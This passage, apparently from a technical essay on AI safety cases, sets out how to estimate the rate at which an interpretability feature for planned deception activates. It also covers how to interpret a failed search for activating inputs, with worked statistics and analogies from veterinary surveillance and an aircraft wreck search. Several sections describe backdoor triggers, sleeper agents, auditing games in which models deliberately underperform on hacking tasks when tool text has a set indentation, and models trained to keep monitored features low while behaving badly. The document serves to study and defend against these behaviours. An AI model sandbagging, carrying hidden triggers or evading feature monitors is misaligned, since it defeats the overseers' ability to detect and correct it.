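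|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.62 | – | – |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | – | 28 | 4,547 |

The likely reason is that the two studies treat estimates of zero differently. Importance sampling often found no hits for the rarest tokens, and the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which turned each zero into a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu object that the true probabilities are unknown in practice. Their loss gives a large but finite penalty for a zero. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had worsened QLD's results.

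Parulekar and Liu's objection seems right for a safety claim. A developer who runs MHIS on one feature and gets zero cannot make the adjustment, and could easily mistake the zero for evidence that the feature never activates.

Even the best results are poor. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, a loss of 28 in the third column would mean a factor of about 250, although a few very large errors may account for much of the loss. When errors in both directions counted equally, splitting clearly beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models, but the two were nearly tied in the two-layer model. Some of the true values are also uncertain, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, and the measured value is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD.

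QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does best when the loss penalises underestimates more heavily. Overestimating is the safer error for an inactivity claim, since it might lead developers to reject a safe model but not to approve a dangerous one. However, QLD's estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. On hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, its loss under this heavier penalty was about 14,600, compared with 3 to 6 in most other cases. It must therefore have badly underestimated at least some tokens.

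Splitting also sometimes severely underestimates probabilities, and how often it does so depends heavily on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu checked 12 tokens on hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model. With their chosen Student-t distribution, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution.

Developers can't detect such errors by running the method again. Five runs on the same token gave nearly the same estimate, but the error varied greatly between tokens. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in the errors. Splitting also needed 800 to 1,000 times as much computation per token as QLD, so the two methods were not compared using equal computation.

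### Putting a feature in place of an output token

Neither study tested a feature threshold, so this is an adaptation. The event becomes a(x) ≥ τ, and the score s(x) becomes the feature's highest pre-activation at any position in the input, as in input optimisation.

The main difficulty with importance sampling is that it needs D(x), the probability of each exact input, which nobody knows for real conversations. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of a separate generative model, which can compute the probability of any text it might generate. The estimate would then apply only to simulated conversations.

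Long inputs make the weights harder to control. If Q makes each of 5,000 tokens 1% more likely than D does, the weight is 1.01⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Small differences between inputs can then change their weights by many orders of magnitude, and one or two inputs can dominate the estimate. Developers could limit this problem by changing only a short part of each conversation.

Steering might provide a better Q. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who amplify internal directions in a model to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt more common, then reweight the answers to estimate how often the original model gives them. For features that activate while the model generates its own text, developers could similarly amplify the feature during generation and estimate how often it activates without amplification.

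QLD can't be applied directly to SAE features. A token is chosen only if it outscores more than 48,000 others, which depends on many directions in the model's final vector, but an SAE feature's pre-activation at one position depends only on the direction wᵢ. QLD chooses the direction in which the event is nearest, which after rescaling is the feature's own direction, so the remainder contributes nothing to the pre-activation. If none of the 65,536 real vectors reaches τ, none of the 4.3 billion artificial vectors built from them will either.

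Developers could get around this by choosing a direction at 45 degrees to the feature's, so that each part accounts for half of the variation in the score. But there are many such directions, and the estimate could depend on which one they pick.

Splitting suits a feature more naturally because Parulekar and Liu already define the event as a score reaching a threshold. But if developers fit the distribution at the same layer as the SAE, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. If τ is six standard deviations above the average pre-activation, a normal distribution gives a probability of about one in a billion, while a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the number Parulekar and Liu used, gives about one in 3,500. Developers may not be able to tell from the recorded vectors which distribution is right that far from the average.

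To use the model's own computation, developers would have to apply splitting at an earlier layer and run the later layers from there. But a transformer's later layers combine information from many positions, so the method would have to move the vectors at all those positions together. For a 5,000-token conversation, that means moving 5,000 vectors instead of one.

Wu and Hilton also suggest a use for these estimates beyond D. Developers worried that a model behaves well only during testing could define a distribution broad enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model might meet after release. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic behaviour under this distribution. The behaviour must be defined very strictly, because otherwise accidental cases would far outnumber real ones. Stray activations would cause the same problem for a feature.

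Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower such estimates as a way to make rare failures less likely. Developers might be tempted to do this if the estimate for a feature in a safety case was too high, but it would break the rule in Anthropic's sketch against training the model on the features. The estimate could fall because the model had stopped planning deception, or because it had started to represent the plan somewhere else.

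### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The highest activation in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and the pattern of that rise can be used to forecast the highest activation in larger samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried this approach on commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They studied each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a bad output. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so each query provides a probability to forecast from, even when the sampled answer is harmless.

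They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that the highest scores follow a simple rule. The logarithm of the share of queries above a level z falls in a straight line:

ln P(ψ ≥ z) = c − kz

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for z gives the score that about one query in n exceeds:

z(n) = (ln n + c)/k

Jones and colleagues estimate c and k by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many kinds of data, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this form. For other kinds, it approaches one of two other distributions. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel distribution with experiments and an analogy to how language models improve with training, but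 they don't prove that it applies.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

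Another of their tests is closer to testing the claim that a feature never activates. They forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a cut-off so high that a sample of the size they used would contain, on average, less than one such query. This time, their forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

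With a feature, developers could use the pre-activation directly as the score, although Jones and colleagues did not test this. Take the invented data from the section on thresholds, in which 24 of a million messages reached an activation of 2 and two messages reached 4. The rate fell by a factor of 12 over two units of activation. If it keeps falling at that speed, the rate at τ = 10 is

2 × 10⁻⁶ / 12³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹

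A full fit would use the ten highest values instead of two counts. But even this rough estimate is much lower than the limit of 3 in a million obtained from seeing no activations, because it takes into account how far below the threshold the observed messages were.

Extrapolation assumes that the tail continues smoothly. Suppose that one message in ten million contains a backdoor trigger that raises the pre-activation to 12. There is about a 90% chance that none of the million messages contains the trigger, in which case the forecast stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The true rate at τ = 10 is at least 10⁻⁷, more than 80 times as high. No method that uses only the ordinary messages could detect the trigger, because their activations would be the same if it didn't exist. Extrapolation is therefore better suited to features that respond gradually to many ordinary cues than to features that a backdoor might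 switch on.

Jones and colleagues also warn that the ten highest scores vary by chance from sample to sample, that the sample may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail, and that their forecasts assume the queries after release come from the same distribution. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Using a million conversations to test against the limit of 5 in a billion in Grosse's withdrawal rule means extrapolating by a factor of 200. That is within the range they tested, but the sample is far larger than theirs and the score is of a different kind.

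They suggest updating such forecasts during deployment. Developers could track a feature's highest pre-activations each week and investigate any that rise faster than forecast. This would give them warning before the pre-activation reaches τ, at least if it rises gradually.

### Proving an upper bound

A proof that the pre-activation can't reach τ wouldn't depend on assumptions about tails or on sampling the right inputs. The simplest way to look for one is interval propagation, which starts from the lowest and highest value of every number entering the network and computes lower and upper bounds on each later number, layer by layer. If the upper bound on the feature's pre-activation is 3 and τ is 4, the all-inputs claim is true.

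The bounds are often much too loose, as a small network shows. Let x and y be any numbers between 0 and 1, and let

r₁ = max(0, x − y)
r₂ = max(0, y − x)
pre-activation = r₁ + r₂ − 1.5

Both r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. This bound is positive, so it doesn't rule out activation. But r₁ and r₂ can't both be positive, so the true maximum is −0.5 and the feature never activates. Interval propagation ignores this constraint because it treats r₁ and r₂ separately.

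Linear bound propagation keeps some of these connections by bounding each number with a formula in the inputs. Because x − y lies between −1 and 1, r₁ is at most (x − y + 1)/2 and r₂ is at most (y − x + 1)/2. The two formulas add up to 1, so the pre-activation is at most −0.5, which proves that the feature stays inactive. The bound is exact here, but in a deep network each layer usually loosens the bounds somewhat. If each layer doubled their width, 30 layers would make them about a billion times too wide.

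Most learned features have known activating inputs, so even a tighter method could not prove that no input activates them. A useful proof would have to cover a narrower range of inputs, such as a fixed template with a few blanks, or bound the share of inputs that activate the feature.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of this second kind, but for accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, but Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. Each model pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most.

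One proof shows that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Shorter proofs simplify the model's internal calculations and assume the worst case for everything the simplification leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved, on average | Errors the proof still allows |
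|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 4.7% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the model works | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |

Some even weaker versions proved an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is almost no information. Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small errors that look like noise. In practice, these errors mostly don't add up, but nobody has a short argument for why, so the proof has to assume that they do. The researchers expect the same problem in other networks.

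The same form of theorem could in principle apply to a feature. Gross and colleagues bound the average of a score over a distribution of inputs, and the score can be any formally stated property. If the score is 1 when the feature is inactive and 0 when it is active, a proof that the average is at least 1 − ε proves that the feature activates with probability at most ε. But the second proof in the table would only establish ε = 4.7%, and a safety case may need something like 5 × 10⁻⁹. Finding no activations in a sample of 64 inputs would give about the same limit as that proof, at 95% confidence instead of certainty.

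*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any explanation of how a model works, since a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof. For safety claims about language models, size is the bigger obstacle. Gross and colleagues analysed transformers with about 8,300 parameters each, while Gemma 2 2B has hundreds of thousands of times as many. Their transformers also lack the MLP layers that make up much of an ordinary language model. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimating what typically happens in the unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst. Such estimates could be much tighter, but would not be proofs.

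## What a failed search establishes

Suppose the developers sample conversations, run input optimisation and employ a red team, and no input reaches τ. How much this should reduce belief in an activating input depends on how likely one was before the search and on search power, the probability that the search finds an activating input if one exists.

### Updating on a failed search

Let π be the probability, before the search, that an activating input exists in the stated range, and let s be the search power. The search fails if no such input exists, which has probability 1 − π, or if one exists and the search misses it, which has probability π(1 − s). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an activating input exists after a failed search is

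π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If 200 of 1,000 models have an activating input, π is 0.2. A search with s = 0.6 finds an activating input in 120 of those 200 models. Of the 880 models without a hit, 80 (about 9%) have an activating input. A search with s = 0.05 finds an activating input in only 10 of the 200, and 190 of the remaining 990 models (about 19%) have one. A developer could truthfully report finding nothing after either search, but the weaker search barely lowers the probability that an activating input exists, from 20% to about 19%.

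The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − s, whatever they were before. A developer who reports s therefore lets readers start from their own π:

| Probability before the search | After, s = 0.05 | After, s = 0.6 | After, s = 0.95 | After, s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
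| 20% | 19% | 9% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 49% | 29% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 31% | 8.3% |

For the all-inputs claim, π is close to 1 for any feature learned from activating examples, so the formula is useful mainly for narrower ranges, where π is a matter of judgement. Veterinary researchers have the same difficulty when they try to show that a country is free from an infection. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies the same formula to a tapeworm that nobody had recorded in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The calculation starts from a probability of 50% because the researchers assumed no prior information.

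One analysis of parasite surveys updated the probability that the parasite was present after each year's surveys, then raised it to allow for the parasite arriving during the next year. Similarly, changing a language model or connecting a new tool to it could introduce an input that activates the feature. If the probability that such an input exists is 9% after a search, and an update has a 5% chance of introducing one, the next search starts from about 14%.

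### Power against what?

The power of a search depends on how hard the activating inputs are to find. If a feature activates on three in a million conversations, a random sample of a million has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance is only 0.1% if the feature activates on one in a billion.

Absolute proof that a population is free from infection would require testing every animal with a perfect test (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). Veterinary researchers instead assume a low rate of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their tests are to detect infection at that rate. For Danish dairy herds, *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* uses a design prevalence of 0.2%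 of herds to calculate the confidence that infection is rare, and 0.02% to calculate the confidence that it is absent.

Developers need to make the same distinction between the rare-activation claim and the in-distribution claim. When they use optimisation or red-teaming, they also need to say what kind of activating input they are searching for, because the chance of finding one depends less on how common it is than on how much of it the search has to get right at once.

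### Repeated runs with a shared blind spot

If a search with s = 0.6 fails, the obvious response is to run it again. Suppose that the method can never find a quarter of the activating inputs that might exist, and that each run has an 80% chance of finding any given one of the others. One run then has a power of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The table shows the probability that an activating input exists after several failed runs, if that probability was 20% before the first run.

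| Failed runs | If every run were independent | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 5.9% |

After ten runs, a developer who assumes the runs are independent would underestimate the probability by a factor of about 2,000. With the blind spot, even a million runs would leave the probability at 5.9%.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this for software bugs. Let m be the probability that one application of a method misses a particular bug. Two applications both miss it with probability m². Averaged over all bugs,

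average of m² − (average of m)² = variance of m ≥ 0

Two applications of the method will both miss a bug at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every bug is equally hard to find. The first failure is evidence that the bug is hard for this method to find, which makes a second failure more likely.

Repeating the search still helps when a run can fail through bad luck, as in the 60 optimisation runs on the "for example" neuron, but not when the trigger gives no signal until it is complete.

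Switching methods can do much better than repeating one. Suppose half of the possible activating inputs are odd phrases and half are realistic situations. Optimisation finds 80% of the phrases and none of the situations, and red-teaming does the reverse, so each has a power of 0.4. Running optimisation twice gives 0.48, but running each method once gives 0.8, which is more than the 0.64 that independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues show that a combination beats the independence prediction when the bugs that are hard for one method to find tend to be easy for the other. If the same bugs are hard for both, the combination does worse than independence predicts.

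In *AuditBench*, for example, an investigator agent that tries to guess a model's hidden behaviour identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When it also received summaries of test conversations from an automated auditor called Petri, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. If runs on the same behaviour are independent, two ordinary runs would both miss it 27% of the time, averaged over the two behaviours, while one run of each kind would both miss it 15% of the time. The methods differ unusually widely on these two behaviours, however, and over all behaviours Petri's summaries slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

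### A search that was not working

A search can also miss its target because equipment fails. In June 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, and ships listened for the acoustic beacons attached to its two flight recorders but heard nothing. French investigators later asked a group of search analysts to estimate where the wreck lay. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. In the area it covered, the search had a power of 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The analysts used an estimate of 77%.

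The wreck of Air France Flight 447 lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had apparently failed. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the later search would not have found the wreck if the analysts had ruled out that area. They hadn't, and they had also drawn up a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that the proper calculation allows for both the possibility that the beacons didn't work and the possibility that they worked but the ships didn't detect them.

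Developers can do the same calculation for a feature. Suppose a search has a power of 95% if the code works, but there is a 10% chance that the code reads the wrong layer or has a similar bug. Starting from π = 0.2, a failed search lowers the probability that an activating input exists to 3.5%, compared with 1.2% if the code were certain to work. If an activating input does exist, there is about a 69% chance that the code was broken, so checking the code is more useful than running it again.

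Stone and colleagues also capped their estimates of sensor power at 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Developers have a similar incentive to overestimate the power of their own search, which is a good reason to measure that power.

### Measuring search power

To measure s, the developers run the same search on cases where they already know that an activating input exists. They can get such cases in three ways:

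- **Hide known activating inputs.** If ten texts are known to activate the feature, the developers can withhold them from the red team and the optimiser, or mix them into the conversations that a program scans, and see whether the search finds these texts or others that work.
- **Plant triggers of graded difficulty.** They can train copies of the model so that the feature activates in response to a trigger, ranging from one common word to a long and specific situation.
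- **Hold out other features.** They can choose features with known activating inputs, hide those inputs, and count how many of the features the search activates.

The people running the search should not know which cases are tests, and they should use the same budget and stopping rule as in the real search. Otherwise they may try harder on the tests, or keep going because they know there is something to find. For the same reason, some test cases should have no known activating input.

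The features and backdoored models that Graham and colleagues tested could be used for the last two kinds of test. The features would make a search method look better than it is, because the benchmark leaves out very rare ones. Results on the password models would be much worse, since neither EPO nor GCG recovered a password longer than one token.

A small test leaves s very uncertain. If a search succeeds on 12 of 20 cases, the estimate is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81. Starting from π = 0.2, the probability after a failed search could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. Even 20 successes out of 20 show only that s is at least about 0.86. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 successes without a failure to show that s is at least 0.99. Twenty triggers of nearly the same kind also give less information than twenty different ones.

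### Known cases may be too easy

The main weakness of all three tests is that the known cases may be easier to find than an input that activates the feature being tested. Developers know of an activating input because somebody found it, often in a modest sample of ordinary text, so held-out features tend to be ones that activate readily. Planted triggers avoid this problem, but they are limited to what developers can think of, and the training that plants them may leave traces that make them easier to find.

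How often a search finds a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool had a second language model write varied openings for the target model to continue. With it, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs overall, and in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer who tested only on models trained on documents would greatly overestimate the method's power. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the measured benefits of interpretability tools on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

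Suppose the search's measured power is 0.6, but the developers think there is an even chance that a real activating input would be much harder to find, which would reduce the power to 0.05. The average power is then 0.325, and a failed search lowers the probability that an activating input exists from 20% to 14%, instead of to the 9% that a power of 0.6 would give.

It is better to report power separately for each level of difficulty. If the search found 90% of one-word triggers, 40% of two-word triggers and no three-word triggers, its failure is fairly good evidence against a one-word trigger and no evidence against a three-word one. The developers must still decide which level resembles the real case, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it.

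### Games between teams

In a 2024 sketch, Anthropic proposes a more demanding test, in which a red team hides a problem and a blue team looks for it. The red team builds a misaligned model, such as a sleeper agent, that misbehaves in one context. It knows the blue team's methods but not which features the blue team watches. It must also explain how such a model could plausibly arise from training, for instance through poisoned data. The blue team then learns the features, selects those of concern and monitors them. In the imagined results, the blue team catches every sleeper agent, either before deployment or as it misbehaves.

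Detecting the feature when it activates after release shows that the monitor works, but it doesn't show that the blue team could have found an activating input before release. To measure search power, the developers should count only the models for which the blue team found such an input before release.

The sketch describes several possible problems with the game. It isn't clear whether the blue team's methods have passed if the red team wins a round and the blue team then improves the methods and wins every later round. Misaligned models are also hard to build, so their variety may be limited, and over many rounds the blue team's methods could overfit to them even if nobody tells the blue team how they were made. Real misalignment may arise in a different way. On the other hand, the game could be unrealistically hard if the red team can insert backdoors that affect very specific situations.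 The requirement for a plausible explanation is meant to prevent this, but the teams could interpret it in ways that favour one side.

The updating formula can help set the passing mark. To lower the probability of an activating input from 20% to 1%, a search needs a power, s, of about 0.96. Establishing that power at 95% confidence takes more than 70 rounds without a loss, which would be very expensive. Ten wins out of ten show only that s is at least 0.74 at the same confidence, which is enough to lower 20% to about 6%. If the blue team changes its methods after a loss, the count should start again with new models. *AuditBench* takes a similar precaution by setting aside 12 of its 56 models for developing tools.

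The UK AI Security Institute has since run a real game of this kind with outside collaborators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. One of these did badly on hacking tasks when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, and did well when they had two spaces. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

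The referee decided in advance that the blue team would win only if it gave every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and every harmless one at most 50%, with understandable evidence for each model it judged to be underperforming. In 160 person-hours, the team classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two underperformers. In another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

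The blue team identified one of the two underperforming models in each phase. One success out of two is consistent with any detection rate from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a trial game) and a single team are too few to estimate the rate. After learning the answers, they also tried more methods, including SAEs, but they don't regard success under those conditions as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Their later analysis suggests that the team could have caught the second model with time for one more training test. Readers can therefore conclude little from a failed search unless they know when it stopped and why.

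### From "not found" to "absent"

Developers may want to draw three different conclusions from a failed search:

1. These methods, with this much effort, found no input in the stated range that reaches τ.
2. No such input exists.
3. The model doesn't have the behaviour that the feature is supposed to represent.

The search record establishes the first. The second depends on π and s. The third also depends on v, the probability that the behaviour, if the model has it, would bring the feature to τ on at least one input in the range. If nothing else activates the feature, the same formula applies with vs in place of s. Suppose the probability that the model sometimes plans deception is 20% before the search. With s = 0.6 and v = 0.9, a failed search lowers it to about 10%. With v = 0.5, it falls only to 15%, and even a perfect search could not lower it below 11%. If the feature is unreliable,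 the developers should work on finding a better one instead of searching longer.

### If the developers trained the model against the feature

Training can greatly reduce v. If the developers penalise the model whenever its deception feature activates, the next search may find nothing only because the model represents its plans elsewhere. If training lowers v from 0.9 to 0.2 and everything else in the example stays the same, the failed search lowers the probability of deception only from 20% to 18%.

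Anthropic's sketch therefore keeps the learned features out of the training objective. The imagined developers argue that training then gives the model no incentive to suppress the features, and that working out how to suppress them without one would take abilities far beyond what they consider plausible. The sketch acknowledges that the rule could be a serious drawback if training on the features turns out to be useful, and suggests that a weaker version might be enough. Researchers have shown that models can be trained to behave badly while keeping the activations of monitored features low. Taylor and colleagues didn't let their red team train against detectors of this kind, so their game doesn't test what happens when developers break the rule.

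Developers can also select against a feature without training on it. Suppose they retrain the model each time a search finds an activating input, and release the first version that passes. If every version has an activating input and the search finds one with probability s = 0.6, each version has a 40% chance of passing, so the developers need 2.5 attempts on average. They should report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

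### What a report should state

Meletis and colleagues say that before researchers look for an infection, they have to define a case, the population and period the claim covers, and the design prevalence. A report on a failed search for activating inputs needs similar definitions and an account of the search. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature and τ | One named feature in one named dictionary; τ = 5, fixed before the search |
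| Range of inputs | Fluent conversations of up to 20,000 tokens, with three permitted system prompts and including tool outputs |
| Methods | Random sampling, input optimisation and red-teaming, with the settings for each |
| Compute and effort | A million conversations of 5,000 tokens; 1,000 optimisation runs; 400 hours of red-teaming |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first confirmed hit or when the budget runs out |
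| Measured power | Found 27 of 30 one-word triggers, 12 of 30 two-word triggers and none of 30 three-word triggers |
| Near misses | Highest pre-activation 4.6, on a garbled prompt outside the range; 4.1 on fluent text |
| Use in training | Never part of the training objective; no earlier version failed the search |

The basic formula doesn't account for how close a failed search came to τ. Suppose a search with s = 0.6 has a near miss, meaning it gets within 20% of τ, in half the cases where it fails to find an existing activating input and in 10% of the cases where none exists. Starting from π = 0.2, a failed search with a near miss raises the probability of an activating input to 33%, while one without a near miss lowers it to about 5%. The developers can use their planted cases to estimate how often a search that misses an existing input has a near miss, provided they record the highest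 pre-activation in every failed run.
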